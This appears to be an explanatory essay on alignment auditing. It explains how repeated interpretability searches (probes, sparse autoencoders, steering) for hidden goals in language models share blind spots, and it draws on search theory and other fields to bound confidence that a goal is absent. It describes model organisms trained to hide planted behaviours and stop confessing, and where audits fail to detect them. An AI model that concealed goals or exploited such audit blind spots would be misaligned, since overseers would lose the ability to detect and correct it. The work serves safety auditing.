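# Correlated misses in repeated interpretability searches and the limit on confidence that a hidden goal is absent

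## What does a clean sweep for a hidden goal tell us?

A hidden goal is an objective or disposition that an AI model has but does not reveal under ordinary questioning. The concern applies mainly to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents. Training adjusts billions of numbers in such a network but doesn't produce a list of its objectives that an inspector could read. A model can therefore behave well in tests and still have a disposition, such as loyalty to one government, that appears only in particular circumstances.

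Searching for a hidden goal is part of alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines as investigating AI systems "for hidden or unintended behaviors". The team built 56 language models for auditors to practise on and trained one of 14 hidden behaviours into each. These behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them further to stop confessing. Researchers call a model altered in this way a model organism, and the behaviour inside it is a planted target. Planted targets make it possible to score a search, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the search was poor.

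Auditors have two broad kinds of tools: black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box tools, which read or change its internals. Interest in white-box tools has grown because models now do more of their work without writing it out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason the interpretability team at the AI developer Anthropic changed its priorities, because reading the text catches fewer problems as reasoning moves out of it. Anthropic already uses white-box tools before releasing a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several among the methods of the alignment assessment.

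### What the search methods do

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes a new list from the ones before it. These lists, called activations, can hold information that never reaches the output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as "opaque to a human reader". Using a tool that translates activations into sentences, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention it.

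A list of numbers also describes a point in a space with one dimension per number, so we can speak of directions in that space. The three search methods that matter most here all work with directions.

A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a weighted sum of a model's activations. To train one, an auditor labels activations from examples with and without the concept and fits the direction that best separates the two groups, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes. Probes can work well on models trained to conceal something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), they identified with high accuracy which of five hidden concepts a model had learned. However, the labels named those five concepts in advance, and an auditor of an ordinary model has no such list. Even when a probe detects a concept, the model may not rely on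 it, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out.

A sparse autoencoder, also called a sparse dictionary, is a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, each meant to stand for one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes how to train one on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. An auditor can use it to search for a hidden goal without guessing the goal beforehand. The auditor runs prompts through the model, lists the directions that become active, and checks whether any of them suggests a hidden goal.

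Steering means adding a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes or reveals something. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) defines a steering vector as capturing a specific concept in the model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues computed a steering vector from the difference between activations for honest and dishonest responses. They added it while the model was answering and gave the auditor the normal and steered replies together.

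All three methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, so they may fail to find concepts that don't. For the arithmetic that follows, each method's error rate matters more than its details. A sweep is one complete application of a search method to a model. A clean sweep is one that finds no hidden goal, and a miss is a clean sweep of a model that has one.

### Bayes' rule for a clean result

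Two numbers determine how much a clean sweep should reassure an auditor. The prior, p, is the probability before any search that the model has a hidden goal. The miss probability, m, is the chance that one sweep misses a hidden goal that is present. This example uses p = 0.10 and m = 0.30 to keep the arithmetic easy, not as estimates for any real model. It also assumes that sweeps raise no false alarms, so a model without a hidden goal always comes out clean.

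Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal. One sweep of each model catches 70 of the 100 and misses 30. The other 900 models all come out clean. That makes 930 clean results, 30 of them wrong, so one clean sweep lowers the probability that a model has a hidden goal from 10% to 30/930, or about 3.2%.

If a second sweep again misses three in ten of the goals that remain, 9 of the 30 get through, and the probability falls to 9/909, just under 1%. A third sweep leaves 2.7 models on average, against 900 harmless ones, and the probability is about 0.3%. For n sweeps the rule is

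P(goal present | n clean sweeps) = p·mⁿ / (p·mⁿ + 1 − p).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The numerator is the chance that a goal is present and every sweep misses it, and the denominator is the total chance of n clean results. The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a goal is present start at p/(1 − p), here 1 to 9, and each clean sweep multiplies them by m. After ten clean sweeps, the probability that a goal is present is about 0.66 in a million.

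False alarms would change the factor a little. If each sweep flagged one harmless model in ten, and these alarms were also independent, a harmless model would have a 0.90 chance of a clean result. Each clean result would then multiply the odds of a hidden goal by 0.30/0.90, or one third, instead of 0.30, so the odds would fall nearly as fast.

People who search for lost objects reason in the same way. An Air France airliner disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009, and two years of searching failed to locate the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, then recomputed where it was likely to be. They multiplied the probability of each possible location by the chance that the failed search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. The wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last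 known position, so probability that left the searched water moved to other water. But in an audit, the hidden goal may not exist, so a clean sweep also moves probability from "present" to "absent".

Ten clean sweeps make absence look nearly certain even if the auditor's prior is wrong and the method is mediocre. An auditor who starts at even odds, p = 0.50, and keeps m at 0.30 still ends with a probability of about six in a million that the hidden goal is present. The best tool configuration that Sheshadri and colleagues tested led an automated auditor to the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs, a miss rate of 42%. With m = 0.42 and the original prior of 0.10, ten clean sweeps leave a probability of about 19 in a million. Almost all of the confidence comes from raising m to the tenth power.

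### Independence and conditional independence

Multiplying the miss chances is correct if the sweeps are independent. This means that learning the first sweep missed does not change the chance that the second will miss, which stays at m.

Proofreading shows how this can fail. A proofreader who knows no German and misses a misspelt German title on the first reading will almost certainly miss it on the second. Another proofreader who reads German would probably catch it, but might overlook a wrong equation number that a mathematician would notice at once. Two readings can be close to independent if the readers have different training, but not if the same person does both.

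Conditional independence is different from independence, and neither implies the other. Two events are conditionally independent given a third fact if, once that fact is known, learning about one event does not change the probability of the other. For example, if a text contains the typo "hte" for "the", whether a careful reader spots it on a given reading depends on their attention at that moment, which may well be unrelated from one reading to the next. For an auditor, conditional independence means that for a given hidden goal, the result of one sweep does not change the chance that another sweep misses it.

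The auditor does not know which hidden goal might be present, so a miss makes it more likely that the goal, if there is one, is of a kind that is hard for the method to detect. This raises the chance that the next sweep will miss it too. The sweeps can therefore be dependent for someone who knows only that some goal is present, even if they are conditionally independent given any particular goal.

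Suppose that half of the possible hidden goals are easy, with a miss chance of 0.10, and the other half are hard, with a miss chance of 0.50. The average is still 0.30, so the first clean sweep provides as much evidence as before. But five in six of the goals that survive it are hard, so the second sweep misses a surviving goal with probability 0.43 and the third with probability 0.48. The table gives the probability that a goal is present after n clean sweeps in both cases, with p = 0.10.

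| Clean sweeps (n) | Miss chance 0.30 for every goal | Miss chance 0.10 for half the goals, 0.50 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| 5 | 0.027% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.00007% | 0.0054% |

The simple formula understates the remaining probability by a factor of more than two after three sweeps and by a factor of about 80 after ten. Measuring only the average miss rate would not distinguish the two columns, because that rate is 0.30 in both.

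Let m(g) be the chance that a sweep misses a particular goal g, and let m be the average of m(g) over the goals that might be present. If sweeps of the same kind are conditionally independent given the goal, the chance that n of them all miss is the average of m(g)ⁿ. The simple formula uses mⁿ instead, which is too low for two or more sweeps unless every goal that might be present is equally hard to find. With two sweeps, the gap is exactly the variance of m(g). In the example the variance is 0.04, so the true chance of two misses is 0.13, while the formula gives 0.09.

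Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, made this point about proofreading. In an earlier model, every misprint had the same chance of detection on every reading. Tierney replied that "adn" and "hte" are far easier to see than errors in the title of a German journal of probability theory, and that errors in the cross-referencing of equations are harder to see than most misspellings. To measure the effect, Tierney let the detection chance vary between errors around an average of 0.9, using a beta distribution with parameters of about 6.6 and 0.73. The number of errors left was then 2.1 times what the constant-chance model predicts after two readings, 6.1 times after three, and 22 times after four. Tierney added that the warning applies, perhaps with more force, to debugging computer programs.

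Hidden behaviours in language models also differ in how hard they are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated auditor only ordinary chat access and ran it 64 times for each planted behaviour. It identified a disposition concerning animal welfare in 60 runs and a habit of deferring to users in only 17, so its miss rates were about 6% and 73%. If those two behaviours were the only possibilities and equally likely, the average miss rate would be 40%, and the simple formula would give about a 6% chance of three misses in a row. Calculating that chance for each behaviour and then averaging gives about 20%. These runs used a black-box method, and the auditor knew there was something to find, so the figures do not carry over directly to probes or sparse autoencoders. They still show that a single value of m can be badly wrong for individual targets.

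Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview for use, draws on evidence "from several sources, often independent", including an alignment audit, internal pilot use and the monitoring of training data. It also cites limited white-box investigation of recent models as somewhat reassuring. These sources differ from one another much more than probes do, so a goal that escapes one may well be visible to another. An auditor who has run three white-box sweeps has less reason to expect one sweep to catch what another missed. The figure of 0.3% came from treating every possible goal as equally easy to miss. A moderate spread in difficulty makes the sweeps tend to miss the same goals, and it was enough to more than double that figure.

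## How do shared misses limit what more sweeps can prove?

The hard goals in the last example had a miss chance of 0.50, so each further sweep still caught half of those that remained. Repetition stops helping only if there are some goals that no sweep can catch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together, in which case the last nine add no protection.

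Searches for a hidden goal probably fall somewhere in between, so the value of a run of clean sweeps depends on why the misses coincide. The method may be unable to detect some goals, some goals may only be hard to detect, or the search itself may be broken. Each possibility has a simple model that can start from the numbers used so far, a prior of p = 0.10 and an average miss chance of m = 0.30.

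### A blind spot that every sweep shares

The shared blind spot is the set of possible hidden goals that every sweep in use would miss. Let c be the probability that a goal lies in it, given that a goal is present. Each sweep misses any other goal with chance k, independently of the other sweeps. The chance that all n sweeps miss is then

P(n misses | goal present) = c + (1 − c)·kⁿ.

The first term covers goals in the blind spot, and the second covers goals outside it that every sweep happens to miss. With n = 1, the formula gives the average miss chance of a single sweep, m = c + (1 − c)·k, so c can't be larger than m. Setting c equal to m gives Dung and Mai's case of perfect correlation, and setting c to zero gives independence.

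Suppose c, the share of hidden goals in the blind spot, is 0.20. To keep the overall miss rate m at 0.30, the miss rate k for the other hidden goals must be 0.125. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and 20 of those goals are in the blind spot. The first sweep misses those 20 and 10 of the other 80. With 30 undetected goals and 900 harmless models, the probability that a model that passes has a hidden goal is 3.2%, as before. The second sweep misses the same 20 and, on average, 1.25 of the 10. After the third, an average of 20.16 goals remain undetected and the probability is 2.2%, whereas three independent sweeps would have reduced it to 0.3%. Further sweeps can remove only the remaining 0.16.

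As n grows, kⁿ shrinks towards zero and the chance of n misses settles at c. Bayes' rule then gives a floor under the probability that a goal is present:

P(goal present | any number of clean sweeps) ≥ pc / (pc + 1 − p).

In the example, clean sweeps of these kinds cannot lower the probability of a hidden goal below 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. They can therefore justify at most 97.8% confidence that the goal is absent.

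Finding nothing in n sweeps multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by c + (1 − c)·kⁿ, which never falls below c. Clean sweeps can therefore lower the odds by at most a factor of 1/c, which is 5 here. The first sweep lowers them by a factor of 3.3, and all later sweeps combined can lower them by at most a further factor of 1.5.

The prior also matters much more than it did when misses were independent. With c = 0.20, an auditor who starts at even odds can never get the probability of a hidden goal below 16.7%, no matter how many sweeps find nothing.

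The formula also shows how small the blind spot must be for a given level of confidence. With p = 0.10, an auditor can reach 99% confidence that a hidden goal is absent only if c is below about 9%, and 99.9% only if c is below about 0.9%. A more sensitive method does not raise the ceiling unless it also shrinks the blind spot. If an improved method found every goal outside the blind spot at the first attempt, k would be zero and one sweep would reach the ceiling, but the ceiling would still be 97.8%. False alarms don't change the ceiling either, provided they are as common for models with a goal in the blind spot as for harmless ones.

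Backup systems have the same limit. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, explains that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of total failure below that of a common cause that disables every unit. Jones puts common causes at typically one tenth of all failures and finds that adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. If one tenth of the misses in the audit example came from a shared blind spot, c would be 0.03 and the floor would be 0.33%, so no number of sweeps could do as well as three independent ones.

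Cryptography provides a case where c has been estimated. Some security programs need large prime numbers, and check a candidate by repeating a randomised test. Each repetition has at least a 3/4 chance of rejecting a number that is not prime, so n repetitions should accept one with a probability of at most (1/4)ⁿ. Designers often aim for 2⁻¹²⁸, which takes 64 repetitions. However, a memory error can change one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, estimated the chance of such an error at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month in memory. Their formula for the probability of wrongly accepting a number is the blind-spot formula with this value as c and 1/4 as k. The resulting risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the one designers aim for, and further repetitions cannot reduce it.

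The ceiling depends on the assumption that a fixed share of goals cannot be detected. This is plausible if the method has no way to represent the goal. For example, a probe trained to recognise five named concepts cannot report a sixth, however often an auditor runs it. In other cases a miss chance of exactly 1 may be too pessimistic, but using a chance close to 1 instead makes little difference over a short run. If each sweep had a 1% chance of catching a goal in the blind spot, and k rose slightly to keep m at 0.30, the probability of a hidden goal would still be 2.0% after ten clean sweeps, falling to 0.8% after a hundred.

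### Detection chances that vary smoothly

Suppose instead that no goal is invisible and that the difficulty function m(g) varies continuously from near 0 for very easy goals to near 1 for very hard ones. For convenience, let the chance that a sweep detects a goal, 1 − m(g), follow a Beta(1.4, 0.6) distribution. Beta distributions cover the interval from 0 to 1, and two parameters set their shape. This one has an average of 0.70, so the average miss chance is again 0.30. About 31% of goals have a detection chance above 0.9, and about 2% have one below 0.1.

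The chance that all n sweeps miss is a product of simple fractions:

P(n misses | goal present) = (0.6/2) × (1.6/3) × (2.6/4) × … × ((n − 0.4)/(n + 1)).

Each fraction is the chance that the next sweep misses, given that all the earlier ones did. It rises from 0.30 for the first sweep to 0.53 for the second and 0.65 for the third, because each clean sweep makes an easily found goal less likely. The first three fractions multiply to 0.104 and the first ten to 0.024. With p = 0.10, the probability of a hidden goal is therefore 1.1% after three clean sweeps and 0.27% after ten, so ten of these sweeps lower it about as much as three independent ones would.

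An eleventh sweep would miss a goal that the first ten had missed 88% of the time, so another clean result would reduce the odds that a hidden goal is present by only 12%. Each further clean result reduces the odds by less, but the chance that every sweep misses the goal still approaches zero, so there is no ceiling on confidence that the goal is absent. For large n, the chance of n misses falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1.4), so doubling the number of sweeps divides it by about 2.6. If misses were independent, going from ten sweeps to twenty would divide it by about 170,000.

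The exponent 1.4 is the beta distribution's first parameter, which controls how many goals have a detection chance near zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version of this result for language models that repeatedly attempt a set of problems. If the share of problems with a success chance near s is proportional to s^(b−1) when s is small, the average failure rate after n attempts eventually falls as n^(−b). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. The distribution of success chances among the easier problems does not affect the exponent.

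In a test of the argument on the Pythia family of language models, using 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. The average failure rate across all the problems fell more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a small group of very hard problems produced almost all the failures that remained after many attempts.

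An auditor can expect the same pattern if hidden goals vary in difficulty and repeated sweeps are independent for any given goal. As n increases, the average of m(g)ⁿ approaches c, the share of goals for which m(g) is exactly 1. The auditor's confidence therefore has a ceiling only if some goals are strictly undetectable, though a cluster of almost undetectable goals makes progress slow.

### Telling a ceiling from slow progress

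An auditor can get some evidence about which of these models applies by sweeping each planted target several times and counting the misses. But a few sweeps of each target provide very little evidence about the goals that are hardest to find.

Suppose an auditor sweeps each planted target twice. The beta model predicts that a single sweep misses 30% of the time and that both sweeps miss 16% of the time. A blind-spot model with c = 0.125 and k = 0.20 predicts the same two figures, so no number of planted targets could distinguish the two models. After ten clean sweeps of an ordinary model, however, the beta model gives a 0.27% probability that a hidden goal is present, while the blind-spot model gives 1.4%, which is also its floor.

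A third sweep of each target would help to separate these two models. The beta model predicts that exactly two of three sweeps will miss 17% of targets, while the blind-spot model predicts 8%, so about a hundred planted targets would probably be enough to tell them apart. But a slightly more complicated blind-spot model gives the same three-sweep predictions as the beta model. It assumes that sweeps always find 35% of goals, never find 6.7%, and miss each of the remaining 58.3% with probability 0.40. Under both models, the probability that a goal is missed by one sweep is 0.30, by two sweeps 0.16, and by all three 0.104. The more complicated blind-spot model still limits confidence that a goal is absent to 99.3%, however many sweeps are run.

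Running n sweeps per target can reveal only n averages from the distribution of difficulty, those of m(g), m(g)² and so on up to m(g)ⁿ. Many distributions share those averages but differ in how many goals have a detection chance at or near zero. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives a simple example with two groups and two trials per item. Each item has zero, one or two successes, and the probabilities of these outcomes must add up to one. This leaves two free numbers from which to estimate three unknowns, the success chance in each group and the groups' relative size.

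Ecologists face this problem when they estimate how many animals they failed to trap. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that reasonable models can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples may not distinguish them. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two distributions of detection chances that give identical data over six trapping occasions. If ecologists had caught 100 animals, one distribution would imply that they had missed about 22 and the other about 15. This ambiguity arises even though every animal in the example has at least a 5% chance of capture over the six occasions. If some animals can never be caught, the data contain no trace of them.

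*Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) addresses a question closer to an auditor's, because a site with no sightings may or may not have the species. Royle used records from 50 stops on a bird survey route, each sampled 11 times. Observers saw tree swallows at 58% of the stops. A beta model estimated that 92% of stops had tree swallows, with a wide margin of error, while a model with two groups of stops estimated 67%. Both fitted the data about equally well. In theoretical comparisons, increasing the number of visits to 10 or 20 generally did not resolve the problem. The models agreed much better when detection chances were further from zero, so Royle advised improving the survey instead of trying to correct for poor detection afterwards. For an auditor, raising the detection chance of the hardest targets helps more than choosing a better model for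 the same results.

### Counting sweeps by their independent equivalent

One way to compare runs of clean sweeps is to ask how many independent sweeps would provide the same evidence. This independent-equivalent number is

ln P(n misses | goal present) / ln m,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For independent sweeps it is simply n. The table gives the probability that a goal is present after n clean sweeps, followed by the independent-equivalent number in brackets.

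| Clean sweeps (n) | Independent misses | Blind spot with c = 0.20 | Beta(1.4, 0.6) detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% (1) | 3.2% (1) | 3.2% (1) |
| 2 | 0.99% (2) | 2.3% (1.3) | 1.7% (1.5) |
| 3 | 0.30% (3) | 2.2% (1.3) | 1.1% (1.9) |
| 10 | 0.00007% (10) | 2.2% (1.3) | 0.27% (3.1) |
| 100 | effectively 0% (100) | 2.2% (1.3) | 0.012% (5.7) |

Researchers have measured a similar loss among language models used to judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, then compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such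 item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average judge was wrong about 32% of the time, so by the logarithmic formula, all nine were wrong together as often as about 2.6 independent judges would be.

Kohli used a more common formula, the effective sample size, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges count as 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges can count as more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the same formula to ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 and obtained 3.5. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent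 judges would.

Effective sample size describes how much an average of many votes varies, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It is also a poor guide to how much evidence a run of clean sweeps provides. The beta model and the blind-spot model with c = 0.125 both have a correlation of 1/3 between the misses of two sweeps. Under either model, ten sweeps therefore have an effective sample size of 2.5, and no number of sweeps can raise it above 3. As evidence of absence, however, ten clean sweeps are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones under the beta model and only 1.7 under the blind-spot model. Only the beta figure keeps rising with more sweeps. An auditor who knows only the correlation between pairs of sweeps therefore can't tell whether the evidence has a ceiling or where it lies.

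### A search that may be broken

Sweeps can also share a miss for a reason unrelated to the goal. A program may read the wrong layer of the network, or an auditor may set a threshold so high that nothing crosses it. Every sweep then finds nothing, whether or not the model has a hidden goal. The theory of searching for lost objects has long allowed for a sensor of uncertain ability, including in work by Richardson and Belkin. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) extends that work to objects that may not exist.

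Gunn and colleagues showed that this possibility can make unanimous evidence weaker as it accumulates. Their main example is an identity parade, in which each witness tries to pick the criminal from a line of six people. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the parade is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out. In a biased parade, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not.

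If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%, but a fourth lowers it. It never reaches 95%, because a long unanimous run is so unlikely in a fair identity parade that bias becomes the better explanation. With 23 unanimous witnesses, the probability of guilt is barely above 50%. Gunn and colleagues relate this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to condemn him.

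The same reversal can occur in an audit if a working search sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose a working sweep flags a harmless model 20% of the time and misses a hidden goal 30% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the search is broken and always reports clean. The chance of n clean sweeps is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30ⁿ if a goal is present and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.80ⁿ if not. With p = 0.10, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

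| Clean sweeps (n) | Goal present, search certain to work | Goal present, search may be broken | Search is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 0.78% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.41% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.95% | 9.5% |
| 30 | effectively 0% | 9.0% | 90% |

The probability of a hidden goal falls to 0.41% after five clean sweeps, then rises with further clean sweeps. A working search would give a harmless model five clean results in a row about a third of the time, but thirty in a row only about once in 800 attempts. After thirty clean results, the search is more likely broken than working, even though the prior chance of a broken search was one in 100. A broken search provides no information about the model, so the probability of a hidden goal moves back towards its starting value of 10%.

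This result depends on false alarms. If a working search never raised one, a harmless model would always produce a clean run, however long. The 1% chance of a broken search would then act like a blind spot with c = 0.01, and the probability of a hidden goal would fall to 0.11% and stay there. The result also requires false alarms to be independent from one sweep to the next. This may not hold for repeated runs of a white-box tool, because a harmless model that triggers no false alarm on the first run may trigger none on later runs. A long clean run would then be less suspicious than the table implies.

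The fault must also persist through the whole run. If each sweep had its own separate 1% chance of failing, the average miss chance would rise only from 0.30 to 0.307, and repeated sweeps would remain nearly as informative as before. A smaller chance of a persistent fault delays the reversal. If that chance is one in 10,000, the probability of a hidden goal reaches its lowest point, about 0.01%, after nine clean sweeps. If a faulty search still detected some goals and its false-alarm rate stayed below its detection rate, the probability could rise for a while and then fall again as the weaker evidence accumulated. Gunn and colleagues describe this pattern for a test that a fault makes less accurate but not useless.

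In this model, one alarm can make the clean results more reassuring. A broken search never raises an alarm, so any alarm proves that the search works. If 29 of 30 sweeps were clean and one raised an alarm, the probability of a hidden goal would be less than one in a trillion. The alarm is slight evidence for a goal, but it also rules out the possibility that the other 29 sweeps were clean because the search was broken.

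Running the search on a model organism with a planted target tests it more directly than waiting for a false alarm. A single detection shows that the search does not always report clean. That detection does not reduce the blind spot, because the blind spot contains only targets that the search cannot find.

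## How have searchers for lost objects treated misses that repeat?

Navies and coast guards use the mathematics of search theory to plan searches for submarines, wrecks and survivors. Its usual rule for repeated failures is to multiply together each search's chance of missing, the same calculation that makes ten clean sweeps look conclusive. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the example of an area searched twice, with a 60% chance of detection the first time and 70% the second. The chance that both searches miss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the combined chance of detection is 88%.

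This treats the two results as independent. If searchers have found nothing despite a high calculated chance of success, the guide suggests that they may be looking in the wrong place. They may also be looking in the right place with an instrument that can't detect the object, in which case another search with it will probably fail too.

### Looks that succeed or fail together

*Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1987) describes one method naval analysts can use to allow for correlated misses when several detection systems search for the same target. The analyst calculates the chance of detection as if the systems were independent, then as if they were completely dependent, in which case the group does no better than its best member. The estimate is a weighted average of the two. If each system misses with probability m and the weight on complete dependence is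 a, the chance that all n miss is a·m + (1 − a)·mⁿ. With m = 0.30 and a = 0.5, this chance can't fall below 0.15 however many systems take part, so it behaves like a shared blind spot with c = 0.15.

Forrest also describes a model for repeated looks with a single sonar. The random part of the signal's strength stays constant for a while, then jumps to a new value at an unpredictable moment. Looks between two jumps share the same luck, while looks separated by a jump are independent. If all looks are equally good and j is the chance of at least one jump between one look and the next, Forrest's formula reduces to

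P(n misses) = m·(1 − j·(1 − m))ⁿ⁻¹.

Under the jump model with m = 0.30 and j = 0.5, a look that follows a miss has a 0.65 probability of also missing. The probability that ten looks all miss is 0.006, compared with 0.15 under the weighted average. Forrest comments that analysts seem to use the jump model more from past practice than because experiments support it.

The choice of model matters because, under the jump model, a searcher who keeps looking eventually finds the object. That is reasonable at sea, where water conditions change. But the network an auditor examines stays the same from one sweep to the next, so waiting doesn't help, and any jump has to come from changing the search itself.

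### A sensor of unknown power

In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, Richardson and Belkin (1972) treated both the object's location and the sensor's power as unknown. They measured that power by sweep width, roughly the width of the strip that the sensor effectively clears as it moves. In their model, sweep width stays fixed throughout the search, but the searcher doesn't know it and starts with a gamma distribution over its possible values. After each failure, the searcher updates their beliefs about where the object is and how good the sensor is.

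If a sensor's power is uncertain, multiplying the miss probabilities of single sweeps underestimates the chance that every sweep misses. Suppose that a sensor of power a, searching the right area for a time t, misses with probability exp(−at), the form that Tatsuno and Kisi use. If a has a gamma distribution with shape r and rate s, the average miss probability is (s/(s + t))ʳ. With r = 1 and s = 3/7, and one sweep per unit of time, this is 0.30 for one sweep. For three sweeps it is 0.125, whereas multiplying gives 0.30³ = 0.027.

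If the object is equally likely to be in the searched area or somewhere else, three failed sweeps reduce the probability that it is in the searched area from 50% to 11%. A searcher who was sure of the 0.30 would have reduced it to 2.6%. The failed sweeps also reduce the sensor's expected power by about 10%. The reduction would be 87.5% if the searcher knew that the object had been in the searched area all along, because a miss is strong evidence against the sensor only when the object was probably there to find.

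Doubts about the sensor change where to search next. Richardson and Belkin claimed that greater uncertainty about the sensor makes the best plan spread outwards more slowly. A later correction, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* (1975), showed that this is true only after the search has been failing for some time, and that uncertainty makes the plan spread faster at the start. A good sensor would find a nearby object quickly, so after the first hours in one place, more searching there adds less and it is better to move on. After a long failure, the sensor is more likely to be weak, so it is worth searching the same ground again.

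A gamma distribution puts no probability on a sensor with exactly zero power. The chance of repeatedly missing an object that is present therefore keeps shrinking toward zero, as it did when detection chances varied smoothly between goals, and confidence that the object is absent can approach certainty. An analyst who thinks the sensor might not work at all has to add that possibility separately.

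Hall's model is more general. Hall (1976) let the chance of overlooking an object vary at random from one search of a box to the next. *Strongly Optimal Policies in Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities* (Hall, 1977) also allowed these chances to be dependent across regions, as they might be when the same bad weather affects two of them. The calculation then needs the average of the product of the overlook chances, which can be very different from the product of their averages, as it was for the mixture of easy and hard goals.

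Hall proved that, under a condition on the overlook chances, a searcher with a limited number of attempts can choose the best next search each time without planning further ahead. But the proof assumes that the searcher knows the joint distribution of all the overlook chances. An auditor would have to estimate it, and the earlier examples show that a few sweeps of each target reveal little about the hardest ones.

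### Six days without debris

After Air France 447 crashed, aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. Stone and colleagues later assessed how much that failure counted against each possible crash site. For every site, they simulated where debris would have drifted and used Coast Guard tables to estimate the chance that each straight leg of each flight would miss it. They treated the legs as independent and multiplied these chances to get an overall miss chance q for the site.

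Such a long failure was unlikely under their own assumptions, so they allowed for the possibility that the search had been ineffective for most of the six days for some unknown reason. They gave this a probability of 0.7 and set the total miss chance to 0.7 + 0.3q, where q is the miss chance under their original assumptions.

For a thoroughly searched site with q = 0.01, the total becomes 0.703. Suppose this site and an unsearched one were equally likely beforehand. Multiplying over the legs alone would give the searched site a probability of 1%, while the revised figure gives it 41%. More flights could have pushed q closer to zero, but the total would never have dropped below 0.7, which corresponds to c in the ceiling formula.

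The 0.7 was a judgement prompted by the surprising failure itself. Strictly, an analyst should choose such a number before seeing the result, because otherwise the same failure counts twice, once in setting the number and again in the update. Even if the prior probability that the search was ineffective had been only 5%, six days of failure would have raised it to 84%, assuming the debris was where the searchers had looked. With the same 5% prior, the searched site in the example would keep a probability of about 6%, so the map depends heavily on a number that no data had settled. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives examples in which the search plan that is best by the searcher's own probabilities does not have the best true chance of success.

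### Two silent beacons

Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit sound underwater for at least 30 days. Two ships towed underwater microphones along the planned route for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues estimated that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and that the microphones had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. The chance of detecting any one beacon within that distance was therefore 0.72.

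If the two beacons were independent, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. If the searchers would either detect both or miss both, the chance would stay at 0.72. The team couldn't tell which was closer to the truth, so they gave independence a weight of 0.25 and dependence a weight of 0.75. This is the weighted average Forrest describes, and it gave 0.77.

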